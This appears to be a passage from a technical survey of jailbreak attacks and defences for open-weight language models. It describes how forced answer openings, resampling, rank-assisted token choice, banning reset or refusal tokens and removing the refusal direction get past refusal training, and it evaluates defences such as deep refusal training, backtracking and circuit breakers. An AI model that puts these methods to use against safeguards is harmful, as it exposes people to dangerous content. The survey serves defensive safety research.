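D(k) = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) · log [ P_chat(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and D(k) is zero where the two models make identical predictions. As a simplified example, if the chat model gives a refusal 99% probability and the base model gives it 10%, D(k) is about 2.2. The harmful answers came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, so at every position after the first, both models were continuing a harmful answer already under way. For both Llama and Gemma models, D(k) was much larger over the first few tokens than later, which means that deep inside a harmful answer,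 the chat model's predictions were much the same as those of a model with no safety training.

The resulting attack needs very little text. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers when asked directly. Forcing the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate to 42.1% of requests. Forcing ten tokens raised it to 51.5%, and forcing forty raised it to 57.0%.

These are old models, and shallow alignment is not inevitable. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to think through safety questions, reports that their divergence from the base model stays high at later positions. However, a deeper refusal is not necessarily stable. Lyu and colleagues took complete refusals, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point and had the model continue from there. The passage could turn the rest of the answer harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, because the model's tendency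 to continue the preceding text, which sustains a refusal once it has begun, also leads it to continue what an attacker inserts.

### Resampling and decoding settings

If a refusal depends on its first few tokens, an attacker may get past it just by resampling until an answer starts differently. Huang and colleagues showed this in 2023 by varying the temperature, top-k and top-p settings and keeping the most harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 54.9% of their own requests and 84.3% of those from the original study. In both cases, a request counted as a success if any of several answers was harmful, so the figures reflect repeated attempts as much as the settings.

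Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, left the settings alone. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, without changing a word, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods had found a single success. With 100 answers, the methods disagreed widely:

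| Judging method | Requests with at least one success in 100 draws |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B scoring refusal, detail and persuasiveness | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | about 42% |

The first method counts gibberish as a success, and some of the answers were gibberish. Even the 50% figure could in principle be an artefact, because a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless answers would produce the same figure for a model that never gave a harmful answer. This is unlikely, because the check by hand largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge, though it relied on one person's subjective criteria. If the true figure is near half, a typical request in this set had very roughly a 0.7% chance per draw of getting a harmful answer, or about 7 bits of protection.

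Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that training had made the harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. Their sampler used a top-p threshold of 0.9, so none of the 100 draws could leave a refusal at a point where one token had at least 90% of the probability.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models somewhat newer than Llama 2 (2023), with 7 to 12 billion parameters, drawing 20 answers to each of 876 harmful requests at four temperatures. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the average share of such requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so much of the variation was between refusals and partial answers.

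Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs (13%) produced full compliance at least once, and the median number of draws needed in those pairs was two. Larsen treats this as an easily exploited weakness, which it is for those requests, but 20 draws produced no full compliance in the other 87% of pairs. Many of the unstable requests involved less serious harm. In the analysis by topic, requests for copyrighted text had a compliance rate of 45.9% and nearly nine in ten were unstable, while requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable.

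Larsen's results also qualify the rule that resampling is useless under greedy decoding. Five greedy runs of Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for 73.4% of requests, but five runs of Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The text probably varied because of small rounding differences when a graphics processor handles requests in batches. The verdict changed across greedy runs for 5% to 12% of requests, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1. Some of those changes occurred because the judge labeled identical answers differently.

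Training can make refusals far more stable than this. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model first assesses the user's intent, then writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision. To test whether sampling could change this decision, the experimenters drew 12 answers to each of 104 harmful requests under varied temperature, top-p and top-k settings, for 1,248 answers per model version. The trained versions switched to complying at a rate of at most 0.2%. Llama 3.1 8B without this training also rarely switched, but when it did, about two-thirds of its answers were harmful.

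Twelve draws per request are too few to rule out success by a patient attacker. If a model complied with a request 0.2% of the time, an attacker would need about 350 draws for an even chance of success. Larger tests, such as the one by Angell and colleagues with 10,000 draws per request, have found such rare failures. Still, better training can steadily increase the number of draws an attacker needs.

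The same models did worse when Ma and colleagues waited until a model had decided to refuse, then forced the first tokens of a harmful reply and let it continue. A handful of forced tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. Training made Llama's protection last longer and weaken gradually, but helped Qwen3-8B only a little. Ma and colleagues designed the training method against attackers who control only the user's messages, and they note that it fails against an attacker who can write arbitrarily far into the model's answer.

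### Forced openings on 50 open-weight models

The broadest test of forced openings, published by Struppek and colleagues in February 2026, covers 50 open-weight models from six providers. The models include DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and several generations of Llama and Qwen. The main test set has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

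For each request, the experimenters prepared 23 kinds of forced opening, each in five variants, for a total of 115. A Gemma 3 model with its refusals removed wrote most of them from a single example, so the attack took little skill or labour. None of the 23 kinds was tailored to a particular model.

Two other models served as judges. One rated how much an answer would help with the harmful activity, and its rating had to reach at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other gave a yes-or-no verdict. Neither saw the forced opening, so the attacker's own words could not count as the model's help. In the main results, an answer was a success only if both judges agreed. With S(r, a, v) equal to 1 when variant *v* of kind *a* succeeds on request *r*, and R standing for the set of requests, the two reported rates are

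any = (1/|R|) · Σᵣ maxₐ,ᵥ S(r, a, v)

best = maxₐ (1/|R|) · Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

The first describes an attacker who tries all 115 openings on every request, and the second describes one who picks the most successful kind of opening and tries its five variants.

The control, 115 draws per request with nothing forced, separates the effect of forcing from the effect of persistence.

| Model | 115 draws, nothing forced | Best kind of opening, 5 variants | All 115 forced openings |
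|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32% | 75% |

DeepSeek-R1 refuses so unreliably that forcing the opening raises the attack success rate only 16 percentage points above resampling alone. With Qwen3-2507 Instruct, by contrast, resampling succeeded on only one of the 179 requests, while forced openings succeeded on about 173. Its refusal training is excellent by the usual measure, since it made compliant openings much rarer than one in a hundred for practically every request, but it did little to change what the model writes after such an opening.

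The Qwen3 base models, which have not been through refusal training, gave harmful answers to between 92% and 98% of requests in 115 ordinary draws. Forced openings thus bring many refusal-trained models back to roughly that level.

Among the six large, recent models that Struppek and colleagues examine most closely, the rate with all openings approached 100% for every model except Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reached 75%. The 75% figure requires both judges to agree about the same answer; the rate was 95.5% under one judge alone and 100% under the other. The disagreement may come from answers that contain harmful reasoning followed by a polite refusal, which are hard to classify.

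Larger models were no safer. Within most families, the rates were similar at every size, but in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family robustness fell with size, as the rate rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the larger models' architecture may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that larger models write more detailed answers, which more often meet the judges' threshold for useful help.

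### Which openings work

Averaged over the six models, a short, generic agreement to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, making it one of the weakest openings. Mentioning the subject of the request raised this to 47.1%. The three most successful kinds of opening imitated a message from the system that runs the model (73.7%), cited an invented scholarly source on the topic (67.5%) or began the requested instructions as if they were already under way (67.3%). Openings that garbled the text, for example by reversing words or scattering symbols, mostly failed.

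So current models can resist more than the toy example's one-word "Sure" suggests. A refusal is still a natural continuation after a generic agreement, and many models have evidently learned to produce one. It is much less natural after a sentence that has already started on the harmful content. This fits the idea that training has taught models to refuse a few words later in a response without changing how they continue a harmful answer.

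The most effective kind of opening also varied by model. For instance, an opening in another language worked particularly well on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking. An attacker can try every kind with almost no effort, so a defence against the most common openings would protect a model only until someone tried the others.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the final answer, which gives them another chance to detect a harmful request. But an attacker can force text in the reasoning as well as in the answer. Struppek and colleagues mostly placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. In the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful content then appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer often contained a refusal. They count these cases as successful attacks, which is right for open weights because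 whoever runs the model can read its reasoning. If a company hid the reasoning from its users, less of the harmful content would reach them.

GPT-OSS was much more resistant. When the experimenters forced an opening in the reasoning of the 120-billion-parameter version, it usually explained that the request was not allowed and then refused, and the attack succeeded only 25% of the time. But this protection depended on the model reasoning before it answered. When the experimenters left the reasoning empty and forced the start of the final answer, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on both GPT-OSS models.

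Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B worse at solving problems. The model normally scored 96.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With empty reasoning and a forced opening, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of opening. The fabricated source, one of the most successful attacks, lowered it by 37.7 points. On a set of hard science questions, the average drop was 14.8 points. This may not matter to an attacker who only needs the model to recall facts, but one who needs it to solve a new technical problem would get noticeably worse help.

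The experimenters studied how GPT-OSS begins its reasoning about borderline requests, then wrote an opening in the same style that concluded in favour of answering. This succeeded on 92.2% of requests, as often as the best single kind of opening with the reasoning left empty, but the answers were considerably longer and the loss in mathematics performance shrank to 4.8 points. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general kind of opening succeeded on 32.4% of requests, a tailored opening on 54.8%, and a tailored opening that also ended the reasoning early on 83.8%.

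Most general openings failed against the safety check in the reasoning, which makes it an improvement over a stock refusal phrase. But the check is also text that the model samples, so an attacker who controls the sampler can write its conclusion.

### Comparison with models stripped of refusal

People who hold open weights can also edit them to remove the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activations that largely determines whether a model refuses. Edited versions of popular models are available to download. Struppek and colleagues put the same 179 requests to three such versions, five times each, without forcing any part of the response.

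| Model | Refusal removed, 5 draws | Best kind of forced opening, 5 variants | All 115 forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78% | 32% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning left empty when forced) | 98% | 92% | at least 99% |

Struppek and colleagues conclude that the two attacks are roughly equal when the attacker can use every opening. This fairly describes what an attacker can eventually get, but removing refusal was more effective per attempt, by a large margin for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

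The quality of the answers differed too. For each request, Struppek and colleagues took the most helpful answer from each attack and had GPT-5.2 choose the clearer, more complete and more detailed one. For GPT-OSS-120B, it chose the answer from the forced opening 86.9% of the time. For the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-Next, it chose the edited model's answer 85.8% and 92.2% of the time. The tailored opening narrowed the gap for the Thinking version, but its answers still won only 28.5% of comparisons. Struppek and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and it measures how good the answers look, not whether they are correct.

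### How far the results reach

The 50-model study used automated judges that did not always agree. On GPT-OSS-120B with no forced opening, one judge flagged at least one answer for 47% of the requests and the other for 8%, but both flagged the same answer for only 0.6%. Requiring both to agree removes many false alarms. In the control, 115 unforced draws from several models produced almost no successes, so the combined judges very rarely misclassify a refusal as help. The control doesn't measure how often they misclassify a fluent but useless answer as help, and forced openings are likely to produce more such answers.

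Most of the requests were general and informational, and needed little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues did not test specialised technical questions, which a model is more likely to lack the knowledge to answer. They expect forced openings to work there too, but say the success rate and answer quality may differ.

Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise. They assume that most were, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That assumption is reasonable for widely available facts and a model whose abilities are intact. It is weaker for GPT-OSS with its reasoning left empty, because the model then got many mathematics problems wrong. It would fail for a model whose developers had kept the dangerous material out of its training.

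## Training refusals that persist deeper into an answer

If refusals fail in the middle of a harmful answer because training never goes there, developers can add examples that do. Qi and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each example joins a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r* that starts abruptly after them. They fine-tuned the model to reduce

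α · E[−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

The first average runs over 256 harmful requests. Half the time *k* is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss counts only the refusal's tokens, so the harmful opening serves as context and training doesn't make it more likely. The second average runs over harmless requests x′ and the original model's answers y′, which keeps the trained model's ordinary behaviour from drifting. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2.

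After this training, the model's predictions diverged much more than before from the base model's on the later tokens of harmful answers. When an attacker forced the first five tokens of an answer, the share of requests that produced harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty forced tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of resampling under varied decoding settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model became only slightly less helpful.

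The protection weakens in cases the training examples don't cover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models with this kind of training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 forced tokens. The position of the harmful text also matters. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and attacked each version with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens, placed either at the start of the answer or at a random point inside a refusal.

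| Further training | Forced opening, 25 tokens | Forced opening, 100 tokens | Inserted in a refusal, 25 tokens | Inserted in a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a 50-token harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after a 50-token harmful insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

For the last version, the training program tried 32 insertion points per example and used the one where the model most strongly favoured continuing the harmful text over restarting a refusal. Training on insertions protected against forced openings almost as well as training on openings did, but training on openings was much less effective against insertions. A forced opening twice as long as the training passages still succeeded about a fifth of the time against models trained either way.

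In all these tests, the attacker supplies one stretch of text and then the sampler draws normally. The attack fails if the sampler draws a refusal, but an attacker with full sampling control doesn't have to accept that refusal.

### Why a low probability is not enough

Suppose a model is in the middle of writing a harmful instruction, and only five tokens have any real chance of coming next. Two of them begin a refusal, and deep refusal training has raised their logits until together they hold 99.9% of the probability.

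| Next token | Before training | After training | After training, with refusal words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct next word | 60% (1st) | 0.067% (3rd) | 66.7% (1st) |
| A wrong alternative | 20% (2nd) | 0.022% (4th) | 22.2% (2nd) |
| Another wrong alternative | 10% (3rd) | 0.011% (5th) | 11.1% (3rd) |
| "I" | 6% (4th) | 59.9% (1st) | banned |
| "Sorry" | 4% (5th) | 40.0% (2nd) | banned |

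The correct word is now 900 times less likely but has dropped only two places in the ranking. If the attacker bans the refusal words, the other three tokens have exactly the same probabilities they would have had under that ban before training.

If the model gives refusal words a 99.9% probability at every position, the chance that ordinary sampling produces 100 tokens without a refusal is 0.001¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰. An attacker who redraws each token until it isn't a refusal word needs about 1,000 draws per token, or 100,000 in all, which is quick because the network computes the probabilities only once per token. An attacker who bans the refusal words needs only 100 draws. A refusal that can start at any point is therefore very effective against an attacker who can only sample whole answers, but does very little to stop one who can choose individual tokens.

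The training loss does little to prevent this. If it accepts any refusal, the loss at this position is −log 0.999, or about 0.001. Shifting probability among the remaining tokens can't reduce it, so the correct word can stay more likely than the wrong ones.

Real models have the same weakness. Vega and Singh (2025), in *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, attacked models trained with the data-augmentation defence. After a forced opening, their rank-assisted attack skips tokens that lead to a refusal and, at each step, picks a less probable token from the top 20 that continues the harmful answer. This extracted harmful content even though refusal tokens held most of the probability. The result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that top-k sampling exposes harmful answers that top-p sampling hides.

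How much the attacker gains depends on how they select tokens. Each choice among 20 tokens can add up to log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits of information. Over a 500-token answer, that is up to about 2,160 bits, enough for an expert to write much of the answer through token choices alone. A rule that only rejects refusals adds far less information, so most of the answer comes from the model. A harmfulness score can't distinguish these cases. A fair test of uplift would apply the same selection rule to a reference model and compare how many answers are correct.

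### Lowering the rank as well

Vega and Singh base their remedy on the fact that the training examples use the same refusal after a harmful opening as would follow the request alone. A model that had fully learned this would make the same predictions with or without the opening, including the same ranking of unlikely tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning matches the large probabilities but can leave the ranking of unlikely tokens unchanged.

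During training, PRESTO penalises attention to the harmful forced tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a network weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the network gives little weight to the half-finished instruction that made the next words likely, those words should fall in rank as well as in probability.

Vega and Singh tested PRESTO on three open-weight models with StrongREJECT, a measure of how harmful and useful an answer appears to be. In the best case, PRESTO lowered the average score under the rank-assisted attack by a factor of 4.7. This ratio doesn't show how much harmful content remains, since a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and one from 0.047 to 0.01 would both be 4.7-fold improvements.

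The improvement is against an attacker who chooses from the top 20 tokens, and it may not carry over to one who looks further down the ranking. The sampler already has the whole ranking, so listing 500 candidates takes hardly more effort than listing 20. Picking the right one is harder, since it takes about 9 bits of information to identify one token among 500 and about 17 to identify one among a vocabulary of 128,000. The attacker or a second language model can easily supply that information for ordinary connecting words, but an attacker who doesn't know a technical term still depends on the model under attack for it.

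The model's ranking of candidate terms may still help an attacker. Suppose training pushes the correct term down to 500th place and two wrong but plausible terms to 700th and 900th. An attacker who can tell which candidates fit the sentence has only three to consider, and the highest-ranked one is correct. For the model to withstand a deeper search, training would have to remove the order among plausible terms, not just lower them all. Limiting attention to the forced text might do some of this, but the model keeps the knowledge, and a test of only the top 20 candidates can't show whether the order is gone.

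### Incomplete learning at later positions

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, try to find the particular tokens that safety training has left unfinished. They look for base-favoured tokens, meaning those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does:

B = {v : P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) > P_safe(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)}

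The preprint *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports more base-favoured tokens, meaning tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does, in harmful contexts than in harmless ones. The counts were about 45 against 30 in the first positions and 35 against 25 later on. This is weak evidence of incomplete learning. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so some tokens must be base-favoured wherever the two models differ, and a harmful word that training has successfully suppressed is also base-favoured. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.

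An intervention gave stronger evidence that the differences matter. At each step, the sampler lowered the logits of base-favoured tokens in proportion to the gap between the two models:

z′ = z_safe − a · (z_base − z_safe)

Here *z* is a token's logit and *a* is the strength of the penalty. The formula amplifies the changes that safety training made. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of attacks that force the first four tokens of the answer from 47.5% to 0.2%. But the method requires running the base model alongside, and attackers who use their own sampler can leave the penalty out.

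Bach and colleagues therefore applied the idea during training. They trained the model to imitate a teacher whose logits exaggerate the safety-trained model's preferences, and added a penalty on the squared logits of the 100 tokens most favoured by the base model. They then forced the model's answers to begin with much longer openings.

| Model | Forced-opening success before | After |
|---|---|---|
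| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama 2, the simpler data augmentation did almost as well, at 0.8%. The weak result for Qwen 2.5 suggests that the method doesn't fully train every model. The penalty acts directly on the suppressed tokens and pulls their logits toward zero, so it could blur their order, which the ordinary refusal loss does not do. The reported attacks don't test this because they don't include rank-assisted choice.

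### Answering privately and then checking

A disguised request may look harmless until someone tries to answer it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models to check their intended answer as well as the request. The model first writes a private summary of the intended answer in one to five sentences, then assesses it against a safety policy, and only then gives or withholds the answer. The models learn this format from about 80,000 examples. For harmful requests, the summaries in those examples are based on answers from a model without refusal training.

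Cao and colleagues also attacked the private section with a forced opening that started the section and supplied an empty summary, leaving the model no draft to assess. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of safe final answers fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of disguised ones. For the most effective disguise, it fell from 89.8% to 78.3%.

This attack is mild because the model still writes its own assessment. An attacker who can force an empty summary can also force a conclusion that the answer is acceptable, much as Struppek and colleagues did with GPT-OSS's reasoning.

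The attacker may not need the final answer, since the summary can contain harmful material. When the model had learned only from the examples, its summaries for plain harmful requests averaged 0.62 on a scale where 1 means harmless. Cao and colleagues point out that a provider can hide the private section, but a person running the weights can read it. Their reinforcement-learning version, which also rewards harmless summaries, raised the score to 0.99. This largely keeps harmful material out of the summaries, but the model must then withhold it before the check begins, and an attacker can try to skip that refusal too.

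### Stop and reset tokens

A model can also signal that an answer has gone wrong with a single special token. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a reset token after an unsafe beginning and then start again. The software that runs the model deletes everything up to the token before showing the answer. For a request *x*, an unsafe beginning *u* and a safe answer *y*, the first stage of training minimises the average of

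−log p(reset, y | x, u) − log p(y | x)

A second stage trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, rewarding resets after unsafe text and penalising them after safe text. This stage mattered most, because after the first stage alone the models hardly ever used the reset token.

When an attacker forced the opening of its answer, the trained Llama-3-8B reset 98.9% of the time, and the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. When ten answers were sampled per request, the share of requests that produced at least one unsafe answer also fell, from 66% to 16%.

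Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the reset token's probability, for example because a company reserves that token for its own use. They lowered it themselves to reduce unnecessary resets. A logit bias of −20, which divides the token's odds by about 485 million, doubled the rate of unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests, from 1.5% to about 3%. The increase is small, and training had probably also made the model safer in ways that don't depend on resets. But when an attacker forces the opening of an answer, the protection comes almost entirely from resets, so banning the token would probably undo most of it.

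The attacker can also let the token appear but keep the unsafe text, because software outside the network does the deleting and can skip that step. They can also remove the token and resume from the text before it. In each case they need to recognise one known token, which is easier than spotting the many ways a model can refuse in words.

Later versions give the sampler finer control. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains models to replace only the offending passage. It also proposes a separate token for each safety policy so that a provider can strengthen or weaken individual protections with logit biases, but anyone else who controls the logits can turn them all off. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model output the type of violation and then how far to go back. This is more efficient than rewriting the passage, but an attacker who controls the logits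 can still disable it.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several denoising steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. An attacker who runs the sampler can therefore fix words anywhere in the answer. If F is the set of fixed positions, the model fills in the rest according to, approximately,

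P(y_rest | x, y_F)

A forced opening is the special case in which F covers the first *k* positions. The attacker could instead fix a set of headings or a closing sentence and let the model write the rest. The attacker may need no expertise to write the fixed parts, so the text the model adds can give them real uplift.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, traced the predictions of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and found that signs of refusal were concentrated in the early denoising steps and at the start of the response. Tokens fixed early strongly influenced whether the final answer was safe. Later steps can also be vulnerable. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), Yamabe and Sakuma showed that inserting a single word of agreement at an intermediate step can turn the entire answer harmful.

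*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports that repeated denoising offers some protection because it tends to suppress unsafe text step by step. It also notes that most earlier attacks on diffusion models assume access to the denoising process or strong control over it. Anyone running open weights has that access and control.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, adapted deep refusal training to text that can be generated in any order. They masked random parts of answers and trained the model to predict an end-of-text token wherever harmful content would otherwise appear. This training cut the success rate of DIJA, an attack that gives the model a fixed template of text with blanks to fill, from over 80% to 1.3% on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and to zero on Dream-7B. It covers far more positions than training on forced openings does, but it again relies on one token. If an attacker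 bans the end-of-text token, the sampler redistributes its probability among the remaining candidates, and harmful ones may still be the most likely, as in the five-token example.

Other defences change the denoising procedure. The survey describes one that randomly blanks out tokens again and audits the text in blocks, which reduced average attack success from 47.9% to 14.7% across six families of attack. Wang and colleagues propose locking refusal tokens in place once they persist over several early steps. This needs no training, but it works only while the defender runs the sampler.

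## Defences built on internal representations

Refusal training makes refusal words more likely, but an attacker who controls the sampler can ban those words. Defences built on internal representations act on the activations from which the network computes word probabilities. If the activations behind a harmful answer no longer form, banning refusal words does little to help the attacker, because the remaining words may not make a useful answer.

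Developers train some of these defences into the weights, so they take effect every time the network computes a next token, whatever the sampler does with the result. Others are programs that read or adjust the activations while the model runs. These need no change to the model and do very well in tests, but people who download the weights can leave them out.

### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed training a model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to. They compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For a harmful text *s*, let h₀(s) be the original model's activations at a chosen layer and h(s) those of the model in training. The rerouting loss is

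max(0, cos(h₀(s), h(s)))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising this loss turns the activations for harmful text away from the directions that later layers relied on to write the answer. For a harmless text *r*, the retain loss penalises any change at all:

‖h₀(r) − h(r)‖

At step *t* of *T*, training minimises

α · (1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α · (t/2T) · retain loss

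so it starts with rerouting alone and ends with the two losses weighted equally. RMU, an unlearning method, instead pushes activations toward a fixed random vector, but in this setting Zou and colleagues could not get that loss to converge.

The choice of training text matters as much as the loss. When a well-trained model reads a harmful request, it enters a refusal state and produces few harmful activations to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from their examples and kept only the harmful answers. Training then covers the middle of a harmful answer, which ordinary refusal training leaves out.

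Forced openings therefore became much less effective. Their success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral-7B, while scores on capability tests dropped by less than 1%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. In one example, the activations began to diverge from the original model's while the network was still processing the forced opening.

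The model described earlier gives refusal words a 99.9% probability but still ranks the correct next word above the wrong ones, so an attacker can recover the correct word by banning the refusal words. In a circuit-broken model, the scores of all the words come from displaced activations, so there is no obvious reason for the correct word to rank first. This is a good reason to expect circuit breaking to hold up better against an attacker who picks individual tokens, but none of Zou and colleagues' nine attacks involves picking tokens this way.

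The protection also depends on what the training examples cover. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks best in its own category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to the others better than training on cybercrime did.

### Adaptive attacks on circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues argued that circuit breaking should withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet, because a harmful answer needs the same internal representation however an attacker obtains it. Attacks designed to defeat circuit breaking have since provided strong evidence against this claim.

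Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of the original tests, in which the attacker feeds the network optimised input vectors that need not correspond to any real token. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler raised these to 51.7% and 57.2% by using a different optimiser and a more sensible starting text. When they then sampled 20 answers per request during the optimisation instead of one, the rate reached 100% on both models.

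The attack requires more than sampling control, since a sampler can only pass real tokens to the network. It shows that harmful answers were still obtainable after circuit breaking, but not that circuit breaking is worse than other training, because the attack succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers.

An attacker can also succeed fairly often with ordinary text. A common automated attack searches for a string of characters that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. This works poorly against circuit breaking, which may allow that opening but disrupt what follows. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) instead used an objective that accounts for the meaning of the model's answers. The success rate against a circuit-broken Llama 3 rose from 2% to 23%, and to 50% in one variant.

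In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose prompts, scored the results and used reinforcement learning to improve its proposals. The attack succeeded on 100% of the requests they took from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and they checked the successes by hand. It needed no forced tokens or access to the activations.

The most likely explanation is that a model can write the same harmful answer from activations that the training examples never produced. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones, and the training that worked searched for new attacks at every step. The low success rates for forced openings are therefore better read as results for simple, undisguised openings. An attacker with full sampling control can optimise the prompt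 and the opening together.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training does search for fresh attacks at every step, but inside the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part *f*, which turns a request *x* into activations, and a second part *g*, which turns activations into an answer. An automated adversary looks for a small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible:

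δ = argmin L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with the size of δ limited

Here L is the usual training loss. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the safe answer *y* despite the disturbance, by minimising

L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The disturbance stands in for whatever a real attack might do to the activations, so developers don't have to list attacks in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it at four layers spread through the network, and only at the positions of the user's request.

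On Llama-3-8B, forced openings succeeded 48.8% of the time before any of this training, 13.5% after training on refusals alone and 6.8% after the full method. The full method also added similar disturbances to the input vectors, so the drop from 13.5% to 6.8% can't be credited to latent training alone. The true rates may be lower, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from manual checks that, in some cases, most of the answers their judge flagged were false alarms. The full method took about nine times as much computation as refusal training.

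### The refusal direction and its removal

Much of a chat model's tendency to refuse depends on a single direction in its activations. Arditi and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a simple estimate. For a given layer and token position,

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Adding *r* to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it. Removing the activations' component along *r* makes the model comply with harmful requests. Together, these interventions show that the direction is a cause of refusal.

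Someone who holds the weights can do this because their own computer calculates the activations. They can subtract the unwanted component as the model runs, or make an equivalent change to the weights so that no layer can write along that direction. The change affects one direction among thousands, which is why a model stripped of refusal keeps most of its abilities. Struppek and colleagues' comparison used downloadable models that others had already edited this way.

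In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured the effect of removing the refusal direction on 200 harmful requests. Llama3-8B answered 2.5% of them harmfully before removal and 92.0% afterwards. For Gemma2-9B, the rate rose from 1.5% to 60.0%. Coalson and Hong call such models fail-open because they comply rather than refuse when one part is disabled. The six prompt-based attacks they studied also weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%, so an attacker may be able to partly disable it without access to the activations.

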